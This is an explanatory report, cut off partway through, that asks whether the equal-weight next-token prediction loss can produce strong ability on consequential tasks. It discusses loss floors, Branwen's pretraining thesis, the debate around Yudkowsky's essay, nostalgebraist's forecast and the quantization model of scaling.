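# Whether next-token prediction loss can yield strong performance on the tasks people value most

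## The training loss and why its equal weights look like a problem

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. Developers build modern ones in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it would have predicted the text slightly better. The result is called a base model. To make the chat assistants that most people use, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, human preferences or rewards for correct results. These later stages are collectively called post-training.

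Pretraining usually optimizes a score that weights every prediction in the text equally. People who use language models care about some predictions more than others. They want the right drug dose, the step that makes a proof valid, or the line that makes a program run, and they would forgive a lot of clumsiness elsewhere. It is therefore far from obvious that optimizing this score should produce a system that is good at the important things.

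### What the loss measures

A language model predicts tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They built its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens by starting from the 256 possible bytes and merging sequences that occur often, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare name as several.

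At each position the model outputs a number, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if that probability was one, 0.69 if it was one half, and 6.9 if it was one in a thousand. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over all positions. Training uses teacher forcing, which means that the preceding text is always the true text, even where the model would have written something else.

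*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) gives a language model's losses on a phrase from Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The probabilities in the last column are calculated from those losses.

| Token | Loss | Probability of that token |
|---|---|---|
| inspired | 8.75 | 0.016% |
| by | 0.20 | 82% |
| the | 0.58 | 56% |
| prints | 7.82 | 0.04% |
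| in | 1.32 | 27% |
| one | 4.54 | 1.1% |
| of | 0.02 | 98% |
| Mel | 3.76 | 2.3% |
| qu | 0.02 | 98% |
| í | under 0.01 | over 99% |
| ades | 0.01 | 99% |
| ' | 0.04 | 96% |
| books | 0.26 | 77% |

The thirteen losses add up to about 27.3, or 2.10 per token, and four of the tokens ("inspired", "prints", "one" and "Mel") make up 91% of the total. The exponential of the average loss is the perplexity, here about 8.2, which means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models' losses per token are hard to compare because their vocabularies differ, so researchers often convert them to bits per character by dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 and by the number of characters per token. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) puts that number at around five. The García Márquez phrase has 50 characters in 13 tokens, so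 its loss is about 0.79 bits per character.

No predictor can bring the loss on ordinary text to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that in some context writers continue with "rainy" three times in four and with "sunny" once in four. A perfect predictor assigns exactly those probabilities and still has an average loss of 0.56, which is called the entropy floor. A model that assigns each word a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69. The difference of 0.13 is the KL divergence, the part of the loss that better prediction could remove. Loss over a whole corpus is also the sum of entropy and KL divergence, so as the KL divergence shrinks to zero, the loss converges to the entropy of the text, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets out.

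Only the sum of the two terms is observable. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a given word is not enough to tell how much of it is floor and how much is excess. Finding out would require asking people what other words could have appeared there. An indirect method is to train models of increasing size, fit their losses to a curve that falls towards a constant, and take that constant as the floor. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) did this for image models, among others.

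We don't yet know where the floor is for English. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated it by having people guess the next letter of a text, and he concluded that the estimate levelled off once they had seen about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the experiment with four open language models. On web text the loss was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters of context, though on poetry it seemed to level off. A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy of the text, so some of what looks like irreducible noise in a long document may be structure that a better model could use.

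### Equal coefficients and unequal pulls

Helm and colleagues write the training loss in a form that makes its weights visible. For a text of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$,

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $w_i \geq 0$ is the weight on position $i$. Standard pretraining sets every $w_i$ to 1, and this is uniform weighting. (Dividing by $N$ gives the average.) There is a good reason for the ones. With unlimited data, as Helm and colleagues note, the model with the lowest uniform loss is the one that reproduces the true distribution of text. Weights that depend on which token comes next spoil this. If "Kenya" is the true continuation half of the time and carries a weight of 2 where its rivals carry 1, the lowest loss goes to a model that gives "Kenya" a probability of two thirds. Such a model would be wrong about Kenya in the service of taking it seriously.

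The loss weights every token equally, but words and sources can still differ in weight. A word counts once for each of its tokens, so "Melquíades", which the tokenizer splits into four pieces, enters the sum four times and "one" enters it once. Developers also choose which text to train on and how often to show it, and showing a text more often has the same effect as raising its weight. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes deliberately sampling the training sources out of proportion to their size. The model saw the average Wikipedia token 3.4 times in training and the average token of Common Crawl, a vast scrape of the web, 0.44 times, so in effect a Wikipedia token counted almost eight times as much. Developers can therefore give more weight to collections they consider important, but tokens within a sentence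 are still weighted equally.

Equal coefficients do not produce equal learning either. Training updates the parameters using the gradient of the loss. The loss at a position is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all logits, minus the logit of the true token. Differentiating with respect to the logits gives $p - 1$ for the true token and $p$ for every other token, where $p$ is the model's probability for that token. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) goes through the derivation, and *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) states the result in these terms. In the García Márquez phrase, the gradient has a size of 0.02 for "of", which the model predicts well, and almost exactly 1 for "inspired", which it predicts badly, so the second is about fifty times as large even though both tokens have the same weight in the loss.

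*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) derives the same inequality by rewriting cross-entropy as a reward for guessing the true token. The reward is one divided by the probability of that token, which for "inspired" would be over 6,000. The two descriptions agree because a probability near zero changes very little when its logit changes (the rate is $p(1-p)$), and multiplying that rate by $1/p$ gives back $1-p$.

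But a strong pull may not teach the model anything. "Prints" is surprising in that phrase because many other nouns could have appeared there, and one of them will appear in the next similar sentence. Over many occurrences of a context, the pulls towards different tokens partly cancel, leaving the difference between the model's distribution and the true one. The net pull from a context is therefore roughly its frequency times the model's remaining error in it. Frequency matters a good deal in practice. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that under plain gradient descent the loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones, and that this problem is smaller with Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales the steps. But neither frequency nor error depends on whether anyone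 cares about the answer.

### The objection

The objection first appeared prominently in the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues wrote in its limitations section that the objective "weights every token equally and lacks a notion of what is most important". They called this a more fundamental limitation than the model's particular weaknesses, and said that scaling up might eventually run into it or might already have done so. For this and other reasons, they concluded that pure text prediction was likely to need help from another approach. Their suggestions included learning the objective from humans and using reinforcement learning.

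Later the same year, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argued in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that training on likelihood does not distinguish important mistakes, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. For example, a model that gives each of three equally good synonyms a probability of one in three has a loss of 1.10 on that word. It has the same loss on a drug dose if it gives the correct dose a probability of one in three. A better model could probably remove the loss on the dose but not the loss on the synonym, yet training counts the two equally.

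In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), an essay by the AI-risk writer Yudkowsky, Ward A gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of...". Anyone testing a model with this sentence would test the last word, but the loss gives equal weight to predicting "rainy" after "It was a" and "capital" after "the". Doubling the probability of a true token lowers the summed loss by 0.69 wherever the token appears. Raising "Kenya" from 45% to 90% turns an unreliable answer into a fairly reliable one, yet raising "rainy" from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by the same amount, and no reader would notice the change. Ward A drew the opposite conclusion from the example, arguing that if GPT-4 rivals people on the tiny selection of text they have optimised for, even though its training was spread over everything, then tests built around human concerns must understate what it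 has learned.

LAMBADA, a real benchmark, has almost the same form as the Nairobi sentence. It asks for the final word of passages in which a human needs at least 50 tokens of context to predict that word. GPT-2 got 52.66% right. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong predictions were valid continuations of the sentence but not valid last words. A crude filter against common function words raised the score to 63.24%. GPT-3 reached 76.2% without examples and 86.4% when the prompt contained several fill-in-the-blank examples, which showed that exactly one word was wanted. Some of the gap between predicting text and doing what people value therefore exists because the model lacks information about which prediction the tester wants, and a prompt can supply that information without changing the model's weights.

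Brown and colleagues also reported evidence in tension with their own objection. Across their eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, lower loss went with consistent gains on a broad range of tasks, which they offered as an answer to the worry that a falling loss might reflect only spurious details of the corpus. But the gains were uneven, and GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, or whether one sentence implies another. The overall gains already cast some doubt in 2020 on the forecast that equal weighting would soon block progress, though the objection still correctly describes what the loss leaves out.

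### Which tasks, and which question

This report defines "the tasks people value most" by two features, so that the term doesn't simply cover whatever models happen to be bad at. The first is consequence, meaning that somebody's health, money, safety or knowledge depends on the result. The second is concentration, meaning that success depends on a small number of tokens in the answer, called critical tokens (or key, pivotal or forking tokens in some papers). Salience is how much people care that a given prediction is right. Prescriptions and proofs have both features, while a holiday greeting has neither, and a uniform loss is presumably a fine way to learn to write one.

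When success depends on a few tokens, a model can improve greatly while its average loss barely changes. Suppose a 500-token answer has five critical tokens, and the model gets each right or wrong independently. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it gets all five right about 3% of the time. At 0.99 each, it gets all five right about 95% of the time, but the average loss over the answer is less than 0.007 nats lower.

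Whether this is a serious defect depends on which of three questions one is asking, and people often confuse them. The first concerns the limit, meaning what a perfect predictor could do. Here equal weighting looks harmless. Radford and colleagues observe that a supervised task, written out as text, has the same objective as language modelling but is scored on only some of the tokens, so a model that is optimal on all the tokens is also optimal on those. Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the limit lies well above human ability. The internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves. To predict such a list well, a model would have to factor the product, which is much harder than writing the list was. In replies to his essay, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit accept the point about the limit but deny that much follows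 from it about systems that come nowhere near it.

The pressing question for those systems is how fast they gain valued skills as the loss falls. Besides their argument about the optimum, Radford and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, large models learned several tasks from the language-modelling objective alone, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. Two models may also reach the same average loss by improving on different things, one on spelling and set phrases and the other on arithmetic. This is why researchers judge models on downstream tasks, which are tests separate from the text prediction used to train them.

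A base model that developers will train further needs coverage, which means that good answers are likely enough to appear within some number N of samples, even if the first attempt is wrong. Researchers measure coverage by Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. A base model that solves a problem once in fifty tries is a poor assistant, but later training can reward those rare successes. On this view, the harm equal weights could do is to leave some skills so weak after pretraining that a correct answer never appears.

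## The argument that predicting everything requires learning what matters

One reply to the equal-weights objection is that the loss does ignore importance, but this does no lasting harm. On this view, what people write depends on facts about the world, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting all of it must eventually learn the important facts along with the trivial ones. The best-known version is the "pretraining thesis" in Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by GPT-3.

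### From letter frequencies to reasoning

Branwen observes that human writing relies on logic, causality and history without spelling them out. A model trained to predict such writing learns the easy regularities first, so its remaining loss comes from the hard ones. He illustrates this with the story of a model that predicts one character at a time, and he measures its progress in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip.

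| What the model has learned | Approximate loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so all 256 possible bytes look equally likely | 8 |
| How often each letter and the space occur | 5 |
| Which words exist, and how punctuation and plurals work | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to appear near each other | under 3 |
| How words combine, so that sentences start to make sense | 2 |
| Consistent pronouns and genres, so that samples sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
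| (Human readers on the same task) | 0.7 |

In the fourth row, a model that has just seen "Jefferson" raises the probability of a "W", because "Washington" may be nearby, and once the "W" appears it assigns nearly all the probability to "ashington". To reach the fifth row, it has to learn what "after" means in "Jefferson was President after Washington". The numbers are only illustrative. Branwen based them on watching small character-level networks train, and the estimates of human performance he quotes range from 0.6 to 1.3 bits. The proportions are still informative, because the model gains six of the 7.3 bits between random guessing and human level before its sentences make much sense.

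The remaining loss can look negligible. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned how names relate to gender gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each, which adds one bit of loss compared with a model that has learned this perfectly. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is 0.014 bits per character (Branwen says under 0.02). This is hardly visible on a loss curve that has come down from 8, but every reader notices when Janelle becomes a "he". Mistakes over longer distances add even less to the loss. If a story has a character alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, Branwen puts the error at under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, which is equivalent to one bit in more than 10,000 characters, or about 1,700 words.

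He concludes that "the last bits are deepest". Once a model has learned spelling and grammar, it can improve only by getting harder things right, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer or who at a dinner party is plotting against whom. He compares this to human life, in which nearly everyone handles teacups and stairs equally well, and people differ in a few rare decisions. One bad choice among millions can put someone in jail, so a tiny improvement in average decision quality may matter a great deal if it affects one of those rare decisions.

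Branwen also gives a reason a network would learn a real skill at this stage instead of storing examples. A table of memorised sums is simpler than a procedure for addition, and at first it predicts just as well. But the web contains far more sums than a network can store, and with enough data the simplest way to predict them all is to learn addition. A small model trained briefly may only ever memorise sums.

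Valuable knowledge does seem to be among the last bits a model learns, but so are trivial details, such as the surname a novelist picked for a minor character or the exact wording of a cookie notice. The pronoun example may also make the argument look stronger than it is, because pronouns are among the most common words in English and a model gets an enormous number of chances to learn them. Knowing the correct dose of an uncommon drug might also save a bit or two each time the dose appears, but it rarely appears.

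Branwen thought the thesis "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing. It reminded him of algorithms that provably solve every problem, given a computer bigger than the universe. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but nobody could show that a real model would get there. The subtler lessons might require more text than exists, models might be too small by a hundred orders of magnitude, or the architecture might stop improving early. A model might also spend its capacity on surface detail and store ever more facts without learning to reason, which is close to the worry about equal weights. GPT-3 largely settled the matter for him, because it had picked up the ability to do new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. But he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively at what loss this ability would appear, or who could say what abilities the next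 drop in loss would bring.

### No ceiling at human ability

The pretraining thesis measures models against human prediction, but the training objective rewards improvement well beyond that level, as Yudkowsky's list of prime products shows. He also describes a list of hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. A hash function quickly turns any text into a short code but is extremely hard to run backwards, so a person can write such a list in seconds, while a model has to break the function to predict it. More ordinary documents are also harder to predict than to write. Scientists write the results section of a paper after seeing the results, which the model has to predict. Similarly, anyone can make a slip, but predicting which slip a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person.

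In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky explained that his target was the argument that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it. He succeeds against that argument, because the objective keeps rewarding better prediction beyond human level. But this is a claim only about the limit of perfect prediction. To illustrate how little it implies about real models, Paul Christiano proposed a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game harder in one sense than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program that wins a third of its games is doing no better than chance.

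Jan Kulveit's reply, in the same discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, bears more directly on equal weights. A real model has limited computation and has to use it where it lowers the loss most. Yudkowsky had imagined somebody making up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" and a mind so powerful that it gives "mongo" a probability of 20% in advance. Kulveit thinks any mind short of a god would hardly try to do this, because it would take huge effort and lower the loss very little. The example also weakens the idea that the last bits of loss a model removes are the valuable ones, since predicting "mongo" would be among the last improvements and nobody needs it.

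Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking to work out what people will write, or by reproducing the reasoning steps that people write down. The loss does not settle this question. One test is to have the model forecast a news event directly, then have it predict what a person would write while thinking the event through step by step. To the extent that the second forecast is better, the model is relying on human methods of reasoning. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models reached the limit at which this distinction becomes irrelevant. On that view, the amount of careful reasoning in the training text matters a great deal.

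Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a related argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a model has to understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token" to predict the next token well. For human writing, that reality includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. He argued that a model that has learned how such traits produce behaviour could then guess what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do, even though no such person wrote any of the training text. He said this extrapolation should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He also said that if language models turned out to have little economic value by 2030, the reason would probably be that they were unreliable.

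His argument has two steps. First, the model learns to understand the people who wrote its training text, and then it extrapolates to a person who doesn't exist. The training loss supports only the first step, because it tests the model only on passages that real people wrote. Two models with the same loss could extrapolate very differently, so finding out whether the second step works requires asking the model and checking its answers.

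There is some direct evidence that training on prediction builds mechanisms more elaborate than word association. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes how a team at Anthropic studied the way its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents quantities such as the current character count as positions on helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and it compares them by rotating the curves. The essay likens this to a child who learns addition because only addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Both cases support the thesis that prediction can produce real procedures. But line breaks matter very little to readers and occur in a vast number of documents, so the model's skill at predicting them is what one would expect from Kulveit's point about economy.

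### Whether useful ability arrives fast enough

The best early reply on the question of speed came from a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He wrote it in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November, with a warning that he no longer fully endorsed all of it. He reconstructed the enthusiasts' case in four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss just by adding computation and data.
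2. This could continue all the way to the entropy floor.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in the text would have a large share of all human abilities. It could write a textbook on an obscure branch of mathematics, or play every part in a debate between leading economists.
4. Models get smarter fast enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter.

He accepted the first three steps. The first is a forecast about the loss, the second and third concern the limit, and only the fourth connects the limit to models that people will build. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times the computation, the fourth step holds. If it takes 10^100 times the computation, the first three steps can be true but irrelevant to any model people will build. He also imagined that the abilities people care about might depend on the last small reduction in loss above the entropy floor, a difference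 too small to distinguish from sampling noise without a vastly larger test set. This is a drawback of Branwen's claim about the last bits, because the closer the valuable bits are to the floor, the longer it takes to reach them, even though a very low loss is then worth more.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* extrapolates a curve in which the loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.048. Ten times the computation therefore lowers the loss by about 10%, and a thousand times lowers it by about 28%. For a model at one bit per character, a 10% reduction saves about seven bits in a sentence as long as the one about Janelle. That is more than the model would save by learning to predict the pronoun. But the curve gives only the total loss, so the seven bits might come from better predictions of any part of the text.

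The evidence for the fourth step was mostly that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist thought that people had measured this badly. A larger model may do better on a prompted test because it is better at the task or at guessing which task the tester has in mind. The pseudonymous researcher janus had found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it had often produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that developers had trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 was capable of far more than its prompts brought out, or the extra size had helped very little. In July nostalgebraist thought that nobody knew which. By November he had learned of a tuning method that made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size,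 and he withdrew the remark. Poor prompting had evidently hidden a good deal of ability, which weakens the case against the fourth step as well as the case for it.

### Whether a convex loss spreads ability evenly

He also argued that because the loss is convex, training favors models that are equally good at everything, and extra capacity goes first to improving a model's worst abilities. If he is right, equal weights do little harm to neglected skills, since no skill stays neglected for long. But models would also rarely become excellent at any one thing before they were tolerable at all the others.

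The premise is correct. Raising the probability of a true token from 1% to 2% saves a full bit, while raising it from 50% to 51% saves only 0.03. But the conclusion needs more than this. Suppose two skills occur in the text with frequencies $f_A$ and $f_B$, and the model has a fixed budget $s$ to divide between the probabilities of their correct answers, so that $p_A + p_B = s$. It minimises

$$-f_A \log p_A - f_B \log p_B,$$

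and the minimum lies at

$$p_A = \frac{f_A}{f_A + f_B}\,s.$$

If the skills are equally common, the budget is split evenly, as nostalgebraist says, but if one is a hundred times as common as the other, it gets a hundred times the probability.

Even this toy model favors the argument, because it assumes that a unit of capacity adds the same amount of probability in both skills. Each surname a model memorizes improves its predictions, while learning half of the procedure for long division may not improve them at all. The loss is convex in the model's output probabilities but not in the parameters that training adjusts, so it doesn't guarantee smooth progress on each skill. The worst-predicted text also isn't always the best use of capacity, since a list of random numbers has a very high loss that no amount of capacity can reduce below the floor. Convexity keeps training from completely neglecting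 a weak skill only when the skill is common and easy to improve, which excludes a lot of what people value. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly frequency affects the order in which models learn skills.

The evidence partly supports the claim that progress is smooth. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with about 100 million parameters answered every question about American presidents with "George Washington", and that only models with about three billion got the order right. But when nostalgebraist gave the smaller GPT-2 models a list of presidents to continue, the right name was often among their ten most likely guesses even when it wasn't first, so the ability was growing before it showed in their answers. The only sudden jump he knew of then was in GPT-3's arithmetic. By November he had heard of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, whose organisers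 had shown two tasks that improved smoothly and two that jumped at around 100 billion parameters. A later commenter said that about a quarter of BIG-Bench tasks showed jumps for Google's PaLM.

In a reply to the post, janus pointed out that smooth gains on single tokens can still bring sudden success on tasks that need many correct tokens in a row. Over 100 tokens, raising the accuracy per token from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from about one in 40,000 to 37%. So nostalgebraist's claim could hold for single tokens but not for whole tasks. He answered that ordinary writing also takes many steps but improves gradually, partly because an odd word seldom ruins a paragraph. However, a single error is more likely to ruin a proof or a program, and those are closer to the tasks at issue.

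### The forecast and what followed

On this basis, nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language work that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3. They would also get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but this would lead to little. They wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. GPT-3 had written him a Harry Potter plot in which Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in the hospital wing, and he expected GPT-4 to make such errors a little less often.

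The forecast was right about impact, but its prediction of banality is hard to defend. In his second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever described models that did very well on hard tests and had become excellent competitive programmers. That would be surprising if their abstract reasoning had improved little. These results are not a clean test of the forecast, though, because the forecast was about scaling up text prediction, and developers had since moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Sutskever had heard that they now used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining.

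Sutskever also described some familiar failures, such as a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one and then, when told about the second, brings back the first. He thought the models' economic impact was far behind their test scores. He had also become less enthusiastic about scale. The supply of training text is finite, and he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He had an interest in saying this, since by then he was running a company whose strategy depended on new research, but it is consistent with the hedge he had made in 2023. The results that followed are strong evidence against the forecast for language models as people now use them. They are weaker evidence against the doubt about the fourth step, because developers didn't achieve them by lowering the prediction loss alone.

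### What a perfect predictor would write

One objection applies even to a perfect predictor, so faster learning would not answer it. A perfect predictor reproduces the distribution of the text, including its mistakes. Suppose 30% of the web pages that discuss a certain drug give an outdated dose. If nothing in the context distinguishes those pages, a perfect predictor gives the outdated dose a probability of 30%, and a model that samples from its predictions will recommend it three times in ten. If the context does distinguish them, the perfect predictor confidently gives the outdated dose on exactly those pages. Putting extra weight on the dose wouldn't help, because the model would still be trained to match the text.

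Learning to predict text and learning what is true go together for a long way. Most writers know that water freezes, so a model that learns this predicts better and also knows more. Later on, more of the remaining loss depends on knowing which writers make mistakes and what mistakes they make. nostalgebraist wrote that much of a language model's work is figuring out which abilities it is not supposed to reveal. He drew the hopeful conclusion that models know much more than prompting reveals, but his point also implies that lowering the loss further won't make them show it.

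The difficulty is easy to see with unsolved problems. On today's web, the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is" are followed by a statement that there is no cure, or by an advertisement, so a model that had worked out a cure would raise its loss by predicting it there. The prompt could begin with the title page of a medical textbook from 2050, but so far people have written such title pages mainly in fiction and in discussions of how to prompt language models. Training on questions and answers changes the text to be predicted and makes the model much more convenient to use, but the people who write those answers don't know the cure either.

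A related problem with Sutskever's "underlying reality" is that many different accounts of the world are consistent with the same text, especially when the text is noisy and has millions of authors. Scientists run experiments because observation often isn't enough to tell such accounts apart, but a model in pretraining can only learn from observation. Even an ideal model might therefore remain uncertain about the causes of what it predicts so well.

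Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay used chess to discuss whether a prompt could get around the objection. One of them, titotal, imagined a future GPT that had learned from every human game and no computer games, and thought it would model Magnus Carlsen very well but still lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events. If the game records name the winner at the top, a user can ask for a game that White wins, and a good enough predictor might then play White better than any human. Neither had tested this, and titotal conceded only that such a model might someday beat the best human player. Shlomi's method also depends on a label that is nearly always correct. Chess records reliably include the winner, but very few web pages have a reliable label showing whether their claims are true.

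## How frequency decides what a model learns first

A perfect predictor would have learned every regularity in the text, but a real model has limited size and training time, so it learns some early, some late and some never. The order depends largely on how often each regularity improves a prediction.

### What a skill is worth to the loss

Suppose a skill helps a model predict a share $f$ of all tokens and saves $\Delta$ bits on each of them. Learning it lowers the average loss by $f \times \Delta$ bits per token. A skill that saves 0.5 bits on one token in a thousand lowers the loss by 0.0005 bits. A skill that saves 5 bits on one token in a million lowers it by 0.000005 bits, so training rewards the first skill a hundred times as strongly.

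The first skill might be telling from context whether a writer uses British spelling, and the second might be knowing the right dose of a rarely prescribed heart drug. Saving five bits on the dose means raising its probability from about 3% to nearly 100%, which turns useless answers into reliable ones. Yet this reduces the loss only a hundredth as much as the improvement in spelling does. To make the two reductions equal, a developer would have to train the model on a hundred times as much text about the drug, or multiply the dose's weight in the loss by a hundred.

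Frequency $f$ dominates the product because it varies far more than $\Delta$, the loss a skill saves on each token where it is useful. A model that guessed evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so few skills can save much more than that, while one skill may be useful a million times as often as another. Because the loss is convex, $\Delta$ is large for a neglected skill, but not large enough to offset a factor of a million in $f$.

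A rare skill can still have many examples. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, knowledge of the heart drug would help predict a million tokens, far more examples than any pharmacist will read. The model learns the skill late because other skills reduce the loss more for the same capacity and number of training steps.

### Skills in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this accounting to explain scaling laws, the smooth curves along which the loss falls as models and datasets grow. They assume that prediction depends on discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. They also assume that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law, much as word frequencies follow Zipf's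 law. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often.

In the simplest version, each token depends on a single quantum, and every quantum saves the same $\Delta$ on its tokens, so frequency alone sets the order. The quantum of rank $k$ helps on a share

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

of all tokens, where $\alpha > 0$ sets how steeply use falls off and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta still pays $\Delta$ on every token that needs a later one. If $a$ is the loss that would remain with every quantum learned, the model's loss is

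$$L_n = a + \Delta \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx a + \frac{\Delta}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}.$$

The excess over $a$ is therefore a power law in the number of quanta learned. If each quantum uses the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the model's size $N$, and the excess falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If a model needs some fixed number of examples of each quantum, the rarest one it can learn from $D$ examples has a frequency proportional to $1/D$. Then $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, and the excess falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$.

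Michaud and colleagues measured a small exponent, $\alpha$ of about 0.083, for Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. With that value, halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta. A model that had learned the million most useful quanta would still lack the one it needed on about 30% of tokens. Each rare skill therefore reduces the loss very little, although rare skills together reduce it a great deal. Training can still produce rare skills as a group, but any particular one may take a long time to appear.

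To check that the mechanism can work, the same researchers built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. Small neural networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the loss averaged over all the subtasks fell smoothly. But the researchers had designed the data to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

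The evidence from real text is weaker. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several. This fits the theory only if most tokens depend on several quanta. To estimate how often text uses each skill, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, which they took as a sign of a shared internal mechanism. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. Plotted by rank on logarithmic axes, the group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result could also have fit a rather different theory.

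They said discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption, and they also doubted that skills are independent. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. If so, real models learn rare skills sooner than they would if the wait were proportional to $1/p_k$. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, gives the same exponent for size and steps, which seems closer to published results. The paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

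A power law in the loss also doesn't require a power law in the data. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* cites work that found such curves in synthetic settings, including random walks on graphs, whose data had no explicit power-law structure. Its own theory concerns how far back in a text the useful information lies. Correlations between tokens weaken with distance, and a model can use them only once they stand out from sampling noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of the amount of training text. The rate of weakening measured in a dataset of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles implies that doubling the usable distance takes about 3.5 times as much text. Combined with a measurement of how fast uncertainty falls as context grows, this predicted the slopes of the models' loss curves without fitted parameters.

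The theory averages over all tokens, so it can't predict when a model will learn a particular skill. But it suggests that a model can learn a common skill late if the evidence the skill requires is much earlier in the text. For example, many prescriptions depend on a kidney test, and the result may be several pages back in the patient's notes.

### How the loss falls on single tokens

Following individual tokens through training is a more direct way to study the order of learning. Wang, Yang and colleagues did this in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), using over 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. For each token in a fixed test set, they fitted a curve that falls from a high plateau to a lower one, and took the middle of the drop as the token's learning time.

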